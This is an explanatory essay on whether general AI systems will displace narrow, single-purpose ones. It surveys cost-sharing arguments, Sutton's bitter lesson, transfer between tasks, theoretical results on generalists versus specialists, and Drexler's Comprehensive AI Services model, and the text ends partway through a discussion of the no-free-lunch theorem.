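# Whether general AI will make narrow AI systems obsolete, and how older technologies persist

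## Narrow systems, general systems and what "obsolete" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in how many kinds of work they can do. A fraud filter only scores card payments, and a chess engine only picks chess moves. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will attempt almost any task a user can put into words, from translating a letter to writing a program. As these general systems improve, researchers disagree about whether single-purpose ones have much of a future. The disagreement is partly about accuracy and cost, and partly a result of people using "narrow", "agent" and "obsolete" in different senses without noticing.

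### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system does one task, or a small set of related tasks. A thermostat compares the room temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. An aircraft's autopilot holds a course and an altitude. Neither needs machine learning, and many narrow systems are ordinary software. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which extends an influential ranking of AI systems, lists calculators and compilers (programs that turn a programmer's code into machine instructions) as narrow non-AI. It lists Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as narrow AI. General AI could in principle take over the work of both kinds, so the question of obsolescence applies to both.

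When a narrow system learns from data, its developers start with the task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect examples that pair an input with the known right answer, such as the details of a past loan and whether the borrower repaid it. They train a model to reproduce those answers, then check it on examples they kept back. The same procedure works for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening. Because the developers define the task in advance, evaluators know what a test should measure.

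A general system can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody specifically built it for. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes narrow from general systems by how predictable their scope is. A top chess program may find moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. A general system's scope is uncertain. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it turned out to have abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre argues that language models are general, although some people call them narrow because they learn a single task, predicting words. He reasons that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training yields a general system. That seems right for anything that can both debug a program and summarise a contract.

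The boundary is still blurry. Morris and colleagues, who devised that influential ranking, recognise only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their scheme and lists image generation and protein structure prediction as examples of narrow work. But the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes image generators as general-purpose AI. It also includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of other problems.

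In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) consider a two-way split between narrow and general systems too coarse and propose a scale from zero to five. A level 1 system masters a single task, such as one game, a level 2 system masters a family of closely related tasks, and a level 3 system masters several domains that call on different abilities. Level 5 covers the whole range of human cognitive work. "Narrow" and "general" are still useful words for the two ends of the scale, but anyone who claims that general systems are displacing narrow ones has to decide where the line falls, because a system such as AlphaFold 3 could be counted as either.

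### Advising and acting

How many tasks a system covers is separate from whether it acts on the world itself, though people often confuse the two. A tool returns information or advice and leaves the decision to its user, while an agent chooses and carries out actions itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, and a medical AI that suggests diagnoses to a physician with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The two systems in each pair deal with the same subject matter, but their mistakes have very different consequences.

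Breadth and agency combine freely:

| | Tool: advises | Agent: acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Route planner: suggests a way to drive somewhere | Self-driving car: drives there |
| **General** | General question-answerer: explains, drafts and recommends on almost any subject | General agent: takes an instruction in plain words, then browses, writes code, sends messages and buys things to carry it out |

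A self-driving car only drives, but it does so without a human driver, so it is both narrow and an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who also grade autonomy from zero to five, give Waymo's driverless car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality. They give ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. These grades are judgements, not measurements, but it is hard to think of a sensible scoring that would reverse the order.

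Definitions of an agent differ in how much a system must do to qualify. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, includes anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so even a thermostat counts. More recent definitions require planning, or steady progress towards a goal over a long period without a script. Most systems now sold as agents meet the stricter kind of definition at least in part, and the question of whether agents will outcompete other tools is mainly about these systems.

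Agency also depends heavily on how people deploy a system. A bank can connect the same fraud filter to a clerk's screen, where it advises, or to the payment network, where it blocks cards without a clerk. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point about AI agents in general. In its running example, the model, tools and working environment stay fixed, and the developer creates five levels of autonomy by changing the user's role. Bengio and colleagues describe current agents as general models plus software that lets them plan, keep notes, browse the web and operate a computer. A firm can therefore turn an adviser into an agent without changing the model, and it can hand over more and more of its decisions while keeping every narrow system it owns.

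### Foundation models

Developers generally used to build one model per task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes how they gradually came to reuse more of the components across tasks. From the 1990s, a single learning algorithm could serve many applications, although for images and sentences experts still had to write the logic that turned raw data into something the algorithm could use. After about 2010, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks directly on raw data, removed much of that work, and one network design could serve many tasks. By the end of 2018, developers in language processing were starting to share the trained model itself across tasks.

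A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The initial training, or pre-training, does not need people to label examples. Google's BERT, for instance, learned from ordinary text by predicting words that its developers had hidden. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data from one task or field. Bengio and colleagues give the example of training a general model on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning is sometimes unnecessary. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks passably when given a description of them. The breadth of the original data is again a matter of degree. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests looking for data on many economically or strategically useful tasks, which would include a large crawl of the web but not a set of weather records.

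The change spread fast, and by 2021 almost all of the best language-processing models were adaptations of a handful of foundation models, Bommasani and colleagues report. Cost is a large part of the reason. Building a leading general system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain that companies accept this cost because adapting the finished model to each further use is far cheaper. Wang and colleagues point out that a task-specific model usually has to be rebuilt from scratch for a new task, whereas fine-tuning modifies a model that already works and doesn't require knowing how the original was made. However, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a defect in a foundation model passes to every model derived from it.

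Foundation models complicate any contest between general and narrow AI because engineers now use them to make narrow systems. A general model that has been fine-tuned to read chest scans, and that a hospital uses for nothing else, is a specialist model and therefore a narrow system. Engineers can also make narrow systems by distillation, in which they train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" on chosen tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A hospital that replaces its old scan reader with a fine-tuned one still runs a narrow system, though one built by a different method. Wang and colleagues, whose concern is regulation, would still call the new model general-purpose because of how it was made, so two surveys of the same hospital could report opposite trends if they defined narrow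 AI differently.

### Four meanings of "obsolete"

Suppose a bank has a ten-year-old fraud filter, and a general model comes along that can also judge payments. The general model might outperform the filter in tests, catching more fraud with fewer false alarms, but the bank may still run the filter for years. The bank might stop choosing filters of this type for new work, such as a new payment product, while leaving the old one in place. It might withdraw the filter, switching it off and sending its traffic elsewhere. Or it might absorb the filter as a component, so that a general agent handling a customer's complaint calls the filter for a score and uses the score in deciding what to do. The filter might then score more payments than before, although customers would never hear of it.

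People call all four of these outcomes obsolescence, but none of them guarantees another. Buyers may still choose a less accurate filter for new work because it is cheaper or faster. A bank may also switch off a filter that is still the most accurate, perhaps because its supplier has gone out of business or because one contract for a general system is simpler to manage than thirty for narrow ones.

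Absorption causes the most confusion because it looks like disappearance from outside. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language-based models can stand in for specialised ones. It distinguishes eight senses of "replace" and holds that a language model that directs a specialised model has not replaced it. The specialised part may also survive under another name. SaProt, a model that treats proteins somewhat as a language model treats text, has a vocabulary that includes codes for three-dimensional shape taken from Foldseek, a specialised tool for comparing protein structures. An older product can also absorb a foundation model, as when Google built BERT into its existing search engine as one signal among several.

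Narrow systems can do more work even as their share of automated tasks falls. For example, a firm might use narrow systems for 90 of its 100 automated tasks. If AI gets cheaper, the firm might automate 1,000 tasks and use narrow systems for 300 of them. Their share would drop from 90% to 30%, while the amount of work they do would more than triple. It also matters whether we count products or how much they are used. If a general agent consults the same route planner thousands of times a day, the number of separate route planners on sale can shrink while their total use grows.

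### The main positions

On the displacement view, one broadly trained model that developers can adapt cheaply will take over most of the work of separately built models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that foundation models have changed how people should think about specialisation, and *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) observes that the best models for software engineering have had very general training. Eric Drexler, in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, expected general capability to come from a large and growing collection of AI services, each performing a defined task for a user. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that, with limited resources, a system that must both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist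 at either task.

People who share one of these views can still disagree about agency. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful tools that stay under human control, and to refrain from building general agents that match or exceed human experts and act with little supervision. Sceptics of that plan expect systems that only give advice to lose out to agents, because people who can delegate a whole job will not want to carry out each step themselves. Historians' examples support both sides, since some old technologies vanished once a better one arrived and others stayed in use alongside it or as part of it.

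Whether general AI makes narrow systems obsolete depends largely on things people can check, including whether general models match specialists at the specialists' own tasks and what each costs. *Does generality pay* compares a suite of narrow systems with a single general system that performs the same services equally well, and argues that society will more likely adopt whichever is cheaper to develop and use. Equal performance is a large assumption, though, and average accuracy is a poor guide to how often a system fails badly or whether anyone can predict when. There is also the switching cost, which is everything an organisation spends on moving from one system to another, including testing, retraining staff and the risk of a breakdown during the move. A bank with a legacy system, outdated software that it still relies on to move money, may keep it because of that cost, however capable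 the newer system is.

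## The case that general systems will displace narrow ones

People who expect general systems to displace narrow ones usually cite cost, the history of AI research, or the way learning one task can help with another. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems that act will beat systems that only advise, but this addresses a different question, since a narrow system can act too.

### Sharing the cost of training

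*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 forum post, responds to the impression left by Drexler's report on AI services that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computation as the task allowed. In this picture, automation would spread slowly from the tasks that are cheapest to automate to the most expensive. According to the post, training each model from scratch becomes extremely wasteful once adequate performance takes something like 10^25 arithmetic operations. If companies can train one general model and adapt it cheaply, they pay for most of that computation only once.

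The author illustrates the point with invented figures. Suppose a company starting from scratch must spend $1 trillion to automate any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. Companies could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task.

| Tasks automated | Separate models | One general model, adapted | Average per task with the general model |
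|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $100.9 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $10.99 billion |

Separate models and a general model cost the same for a single task, but for 100 tasks the general model costs about 1% as much. The prediction of sudden change rests on the cost of automating each additional task. With separate models, a company will automate a task only if doing so is worth more than $1 trillion, so other tasks have to wait until economic growth makes them worth that much. Once a general model exists, each additional task costs $1 billion, so every task worth between $1 billion and $1 trillion becomes worth automating at about the same time. The author calls this one big "lump" of innovation, in contrast to a gradual transition lasting decades.

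Whether general AI takes over many tasks in a rush depends on how the cost divides between building the general model and adapting it to each task. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, 100 tasks would cost $50.5 trillion. That is about half the price of separate models, but each new task would still cost half as much as before, so there would be no rush. The cost of adaptation includes everything needed to turn a capable model into a working system, such as collecting examples, testing, and building a robot if the task is stacking boxes. In the earlier example, all of this is 0.1% of the total, which seems plausible for translation but much less so for driving.

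The author also doubts that the change would be as abrupt as the example suggests. Generality comes in degrees. GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2, so the $999 billion model would not arrive on a single day. The author guesses that a model that can automate almost everything people do would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one that can barely automate a few valuable tasks, and expects a fast transition if the lower figure is right. Because the range is so wide, it supports the claim that general systems will displace narrow ones better than it supports any claim about how quickly.

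Even if the argument is right about training, general models might not do the work. The author concedes that a general model costs more to run than a specialised one, and expects companies to fine-tune a foundation model and then compress it as far as the job allows. An AI chief executive might need such broad abilities that compressing the model would lose more than it saved, whereas an AI translator could probably manage with far less computation. The compressed translator is a narrow system, so the argument mainly threatens building narrow systems from scratch, and the firms that do it. The author expects that only a few firms will be able to afford the initial training, and that a firm a hundred times behind the leader will have almost no customers.

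Commenters on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed about whether such a world would prove Drexler wrong. The post's author argued that general models could still end up in specialised roles, just as people, who are also general, work in specialised jobs. One commenter replied that millions of fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would look somewhat like Drexler's forecast, but saw no sign of them except among smaller models such as Llama and Falcon. Another recalled Drexler saying that the whole collection of services might be housed on one floor of the AI company DeepMind's building. If that recollection is right, Drexler's forecast is compatible with one firm supplying everything, and the dispute is about how many distinct systems that firm would run.

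### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who later won the Turing Award, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. His explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. They therefore try to improve their systems mainly by building in more of what people know about the field. This always helps at first, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it perform better.

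Sutton's examples come from several fields. The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, entries that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or cylinders, but deep learning has replaced nearly all of them.

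Many people have used Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" to justify building ever larger language models, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in his 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. But the winning chess and Go programs were narrow systems. The 1997 chess computer ran on special hardware and had no use outside chess. These programs used a more general method to beat other narrow programs that were full of hand-built knowledge. A developer today can train a scan reader on a million chest scans without writing a single rule about what a tumour looks like. Sutton's lesson is a reason to prefer that scan reader to one built from radiologists' rules, but not a reason to expect a general model to do better still.

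The lesson may stretch to narrow systems, though Sutton does not argue this in the essay. Limiting a model to one task is also a human judgement about what the model needs to learn. A developer who trains a scan reader only on scans has assumed that medical textbooks and patients' notes would not help it. If that assumption resembles the ones in Sutton's examples, it will help at first and become a handicap once computation is cheap enough for a model to learn from everything. This argument works only if the extra material improves performance on scans.

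Sutton also doubts that today's general systems fit his lesson. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that the internet holds only so much of it. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for such learning, and mentioned the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that researchers could always, in principle, start with human knowledge and scale up, but that in practice they had become locked into it every time. So the lesson counts against a fraud filter whose rules analysts write by hand, at least where there is plenty of data on past fraud, but it doesn't clearly count against a narrow model that learned from the same data.

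### Transfer between tasks

If learning one task improves performance on another, a general model has an advantage that no amount of specialised training alone can match. In 2020, however, the usual experience was closer to the opposite. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, observed that specialised systems often outperform general ones. For instance, it was easier to build several systems that each played one Atari video game well than one system that played them all well. He thought this might reflect a wider principle, since cells specialise more in larger organisms, as workers do in complex economies.

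The forum post comparing the cost of a suite of narrow systems with that of a single general one was a reply to this interview, and its main evidence was GPT-3. The writer proposed comparing the total development cost of the best specialised language systems with the cost of GPT-3, but did not do the calculation. The post put more weight on convenience. Someone who wanted a sentence in French could ask GPT-3 for it in plain English, without learning the commands of a separate translation program, and could also ask for things that nobody had built a system to do. These are good reasons to buy a general system, but they are not evidence that it performs any particular task better.

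Garfinkel welcomed the reply and added another reason, the shortage of data. He suggested that if we had a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, the best way to build a sonnet writer would be to train it only on those. Shakespeare left 154, so it makes sense to train a model on general English text and then fine-tune it on the sonnets. Another reader pointed to machine translation, where training on widely used languages had improved results for languages with few examples. Garfinkel noted that general training could still produce narrow systems for actual use. He also thought that general systems would save the effort of coordinating several narrow ones, much as one cook avoids the discussions that three cooks need. He was unsure whether this advantage would last, because AI might eventually become good enough at building and coordinating narrow systems to eliminate it.

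*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) examines why a general model that learns by imitating experts might surpass specialists. A problem that is rare for one expert may be routine for another, so a model that has learned from both can answer as the better-informed expert would. This makes it useful on a wider range of problems than either expert, but only as good as each expert in that expert's own field. To do better, it has to combine knowledge across fields that share some underlying structure. A general model that did this could displace a specialized system even on that system's own task.

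*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general science model with Biology-Instruction, a specialist model trained on the same underlying biological data. The general model scored 78.14 on a test about protein fluorescence, against the specialist's 2.57, and 72.70 on a test of protein function, against 19.79. The developers credit the general model's greater size and stronger reasoning, but they had also rewritten its training data in more fluent language. The result is good evidence that a big general model can beat a particular specialist, but it is weak evidence that breadth was the cause, because the models differed in all of these ways at once.

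Garfinkel's Atari example has since had a fairer test. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) compared models that learn to predict how a game will unfold, some trained on a single game and one trained on 26. At the same size, the shared model predicted less accurately because it had to divide its capacity among 26 unrelated games. But making the shared model bigger never made it less accurate, because the variety of games protected it from overfitting, which is when a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. So Garfinkel was right about models of equal size, but a general model may benefit more from extra size.

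### The generalist advantage theorem

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a result called "generalist advantage", about which situations a model can tell apart. For example, a clinic's patients might be healthy, have pneumonia or have infectious tuberculosis. A model that only has to report who is ill can treat the two diseases as the same. A model that only has to report who needs isolating for tuberculosis can treat healthy patients and pneumonia patients as the same. A model that does both jobs has to distinguish all three groups.

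Dalla Riva measures how badly a model predicts text by its loss, and splits the loss into two parts:

loss = unavoidable loss + excess loss

The unavoidable part exists because text is never fully predictable, even to someone who knows the situation exactly. The excess comes from treating different situations as the same. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model makes every distinction its tasks require.

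Suppose a general model has zero excess loss on an equal mixture of all the tasks. Because excess loss can't be negative, the model also has zero excess loss on each task, so no specialist can beat it on any of them. A specialist that treats two situations as the same has positive excess loss on any task that depends on the difference between them. The general model therefore outperforms that specialist on any mix of work in which the difference sometimes matters.

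In the clinic, say 10% of patients have pneumonia and 10% have tuberculosis. If staff use the illness detector to decide who needs isolating, it can do no better than an even guess for the 20% of patients it labels only as "ill". An even guess between two answers adds one bit of loss, so the average excess is 0.2 bits per patient. The general model has no excess. On the illness detector's own task, however, the two models tie, so a clinic that only wants to know who is ill gains nothing from the general one. The general model is strictly better only on tasks the specialist was not built for.

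The theorem's main assumption is that the general model has no excess loss on the whole mixture, and limited capacity can make that impossible. Suppose a model can distinguish only two groups. Each specialist in the clinic still does its job perfectly, but the general model needs to distinguish three groups, so it has to merge two of them and will do worse than at least one specialist. Dalla Riva proves more generally that if no model of a certain kind can make all the distinctions the tasks require, every model of that kind has some excess loss on the mixture, so the theorem no longer guarantees a tie. Larger models can make more distinctions, but broader training data can also require more, so Dalla Riva treats whether a given model has enough capacity as an empirical question.

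The theorem also applies only to a model whose internal settings stay the same for every task. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each task breaks this condition, yet the shared-cost argument depends on such fine-tuning. The theorem does not show that ordinary training will find the ideal model it describes. Dalla Riva's experiments used tiny language models and texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, and he presents his predictions about commercial models as conditional. His result can favour general models without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorem, because that theorem averages over every possible problem, while his result concerns a fixed set of tasks.

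### When capacity is scarce

*Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (Stiles and Wornell, 2026) analyzes what happens as a model's capacity grows. Capacity here means how many bits of information the model may keep about each input, not how many parameters (adjustable values) it has. A specialist uses its bits on a few features of the input, while a generalist spreads them evenly over all the features. If an input has 16 features and each model may keep 16 bits, a specialist that covers four features can use four bits on each, while the generalist has one bit for each of the 16. In the paper's analysis, each bit halves the typical error on a feature, so the specialist cuts its error on four features to a sixteenth and the generalist cuts its error on every feature to a half.

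Stiles and Wornell prove that a specialist does better overall than a generalist when the bit budget is small enough, and worse when it is large enough. This holds if the specialist's features are more relevant to the test tasks than average and it leaves out something those tasks need. The specialist benefits more from its first few bits, but extra bits never recover what it ignores, while the generalist's excess loss shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes Gaussian (bell-curve) data, but the same kind of crossover appeared when they compressed features from photographs of celebrities' faces. A specialist's lead may therefore depend more on the current budget than on the task, and it could vanish as general models gain capacity.

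Some experiments with larger models fit this account. *MoEMB* (2026) describes models that turn images and text into lists of numbers, which software can use to search and classify them. Its developers fine-tuned some versions on one group of tasks and others on all the tasks. The specialists led at every size, but their average lead shrank from 3.0 points with 2 billion parameters to 1.9 with 9 billion and 1.1 with 35 billion. The developers found little sign that the tasks pulled the model in opposing directions, and they attribute the general versions' lower scores to limited capacity. However, the 35-billion-parameter model has a different design, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one input, and both of its versions scored lower than their 9-billion-parameter counterparts.

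The gap can be much wider in robotics. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares one shared model for 100 tasks with a bank of models that each learned a subset of them. Each task was assigned to a model in the bank based on earlier tests. The bank succeeded in 40.6% of attempts and the shared model in 27.2%. The two approaches did not have equal total parameters or computation, so the bank may have done better partly because it had more total capacity. The paper suggests distilling the specialised models into a single model that keeps all their skills, but does not test this. If it works, robots could run one general model, and the narrow ones would be needed only to train it.

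## The case that general AI will work through specialised systems

In the robotics experiment, a set of specialised models did better than one shared model. But a user with 100 different tasks does not want to deal with them all. A more general system could choose the right specialist for each request and combine the results, which engineers call orchestration. If AI develops this way, better general systems could increase the use of narrow ones.

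### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) responded to writers who pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself until it can do everything. He proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general ability belongs to a whole set of services and no single service needs to have it. Some services do translation or design machine parts. Others do the work of AI developers, such as interpreting a customer's request, proposing a design, training and testing a system, and upgrading it after release.

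The development services make the set general. Suppose a port wants software that spots damaged shipping containers, and none exists. The development services would get a definition of damage from the port, collect pictures, and train and check a model, giving the port a new narrow system. The set can therefore grow to cover any task for which someone can develop a system. Drexler treats "comprehensive" in his model's name as equivalent to "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

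In this picture, an agent is one of the products that customers can order. Drexler saw little practical reason to build a single agent that does everything. People value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and a single agent would need all of those abilities and a way to coordinate them. Putting everything in one system would hide this complexity without reducing it, and would make the parts harder to test or reuse.

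Drexler's services can perform narrow tasks while drawing on broad knowledge. He gives the example of a translation system, which only turns one text into another but could do so better with deep knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry. This somewhat weakens the argument from transfer between tasks, since a developer can train a system broadly and still use it for one job.

In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander compared Drexler's model to the history of machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Alexander was less sure about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler's answer is that broad reasoning can be a service too. But if a system that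 can reason about anything counts as one service among many, the model fits almost any future. The interesting question is how much work such a system would pass on to narrower ones.

### Tiling task-space

Drexler imagines all possible tasks laid out in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services cover larger regions. A gap between tiles is a group of tasks that no existing service can do. Developers can extend the total coverage by adding narrow services, so the whole system can handle a broad range of tasks even if no single service does.

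The same picture suggests a way to match tasks with services. Neural networks already turn pictures, sentences and products into long lists of numbers, so that similar things get similar lists. Drexler proposes doing this for tasks and services. Software would convert a request into numbers and look for the services whose numbers are closest. The search is fast. He cites a method, used by the Chinese company Alibaba to recommend products, that finds the 100 nearest matches among more than 10 million items in milliseconds.

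Suppose a request comes in to label rocks in photographs of Mars, and the nearest service labels rocks in deserts on Earth. If that service does the job badly, developers can fine-tune it. If nothing is close enough, the request goes to the services that build services. Drexler describes these as large tiles that lie beneath the gaps. They can handle a wide range of tasks, but the first use is slow and expensive because someone has to gather data and train a new model.

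Drexler also argues that broadly capable systems generally work by coordinating narrower ones. A chemical company, for example, needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. Each group can learn its job without knowing much about the others', and the managers who coordinate them need to know only a fraction of what each group knows. He expects AI to divide up work for the same reason.

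His evidence from AI itself is a translation system, among the best of its time, that contained thousands of small networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the networks came to specialise in different kinds of wording and meaning without anyone assigning them these roles. This is good evidence that dividing up work is useful, but the networks were parts of one model, trained together, and a customer could not buy one separately. The example therefore fits equally well with a future in which a few general models do everything and all the specialisation happens inside them.

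### After large language models

Drexler finished his report just before OpenAI announced GPT-2. When he reviewed it in 2023, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that putting many abilities into one system would be too complicated, although he did not think it defeated the argument. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

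He continued to argue that specialisation was useful. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and instructions, which he believed made them cheaper, better and more reliable. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was more valuable than an equally capable group of task-focused ones. He predicted that leading systems would combine several models even for language-only work, and that the most versatile services would interpret what people wanted and coordinate other models.

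The revision changes what the theory implies for narrow systems, because the number of services could grow while the number of separate systems shrinks. In 2019 a translation service and a coding service would have been two systems, but by 2023 they could be the same model with different instructions. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay by Drexler, describes AI as a pool of resources that people copy and combine in thousands of different roles. That description fits both a world with thousands of specialist models and one where everyone uses the same three general models for everything.

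### The arithmetic of model size

Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) gives an economic reason to prefer many separate models. The cost of training depends on how many parameters a model has and how much text it learns from. The best use of a training budget is to increase both together, so a model with ten times the parameters should also get ten times the text:

training cost ∝ parameters × text

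text ∝ parameters

so training cost ∝ parameters²

A 50-billion-parameter model is a tenth the size of a 500-billion-parameter one and costs a hundredth as much to train. One large model's budget could therefore pay for any of the following:

| Number of models | Parameters in each | Text for each, relative to the large model | Parameters in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 1 | 500 billion |
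| 100 | 50 billion | 1/10 | 5 trillion |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 1/100 | 50 trillion |

Drexler concludes that the smaller models could together hold 10 to 100 times as much information. Each would also be cheaper to run, so a dollar would buy 10 to 100 times as much output.

The extra capacity depends entirely on the assumption that smaller models need less text. If a 50-billion-parameter model needs as much text as the large one to become good at its task, it costs a tenth as much to train instead of a hundredth, and the budget buys ten of them. Together, the ten have 500 billion parameters, the same number as the single large model. They would still be cheaper to run but would have no more room for knowledge.

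If each small model needs only a tenth as much text as the large model, 100 small models together need ten times as much as the large one, unless they share some of it. Fields such as cardiology and materials science may not have enough good text to train their own models. Sharing general text solves this problem, but every specialist then uses part of its capacity for the same common knowledge, such as grammar, arithmetic and how everyday objects behave.

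This duplication could remove much of the specialists' advantage. Suppose common knowledge takes up 40 billion parameters. Each 50-billion-parameter specialist then has 10 billion left for its own subject, so 100 of them hold 1 trillion parameters' worth of specialist knowledge. Counting the common knowledge once brings the total to 1.04 trillion, which is about twice what the single large model holds instead of ten times. If common knowledge takes up more than about 45.5 billion parameters, the 100 specialists together hold less than the large model. The 5-billion-parameter models could not hold 40 billion parameters of common knowledge. Real models don't store knowledge in such neat blocks, but the advantage still depends on how much a specialist has to know outside its own subject.

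Fine-tuning avoids some of the waste. A developer can train one 50-billion-parameter model on general text and then adapt 100 copies, so the common knowledge is learned only once, although every copy still has to store it. This closely resembles the shared-cost argument for general models, which also ends with one broad model and many adaptations. The main difference is that Drexler wants a general model to coordinate the adapted ones.

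Drexler acknowledges two other difficulties. First, someone has to decide where a specialised system would be useful, prepare its data and judge its answers, and the people who can do this mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not AI companies. AI companies have found it easier to get money than these people's time, so they have trained ever larger general models. Second, coordination is difficult. If a job involves ten handovers and each goes wrong 2% of the time, about 18% of jobs will contain at least one mistake. Drexler expects AI to reduce both difficulties by helping experts build models and by managing the handovers itself.

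Drexler points to working systems such as Biomni, in which a language model directs biomedical software. His evidence that companies generally are moving this way is much weaker. It comes largely from a summary written by Anthropic's Claude, which he says he did not check, and he asks readers not to cite its details as facts. His argument gives reason to expect more specialised systems if expert data and coordination become cheap, but it doesn't establish that either is cheap yet.

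### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think the goal of general AI is a mistake. They argue that even people are not general. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him. In their view, humans can learn tasks that mattered to their ancestors and do not notice the far larger range of tasks they cannot learn.

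They propose aiming instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new rather than by how many tasks it can already do. They doubt that one model or one design will achieve this, and expect a variety of models that each concentrate on part of the work, such as one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry.

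They illustrate the disadvantage of breadth by imagining a fixed amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks. The share for each task falls to zero, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. This is a fair objection to a system that can do literally anything, but it is much weaker when applied to a company's few thousand tasks, particularly if practice at one helps with another.

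Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that their view is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. As computers become more powerful, developers may need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model can still benefit from working only on proteins. They allow, however, that a system that folds both proteins and laundry might match the protein specialist if it develops specialised parts internally. A hospital or laboratory that bought such a system would no longer need a separate protein model, even though the system's internal specialisation would still fit Goldfeder and colleagues' view.

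### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average on cases outside their training data. Wolpert first proved the result in the 1990s and explains it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

Suppose a bank knows whether two payments were fraudulent and wants an algorithm to judge a third. There are eight ways to label three payments as honest or fraudulent. Only two agree with what the bank knows, and the third payment is honest in one and fraudulent in the other. If all eight are equally likely, any algorithm has a 50% chance of being right about the third payment.

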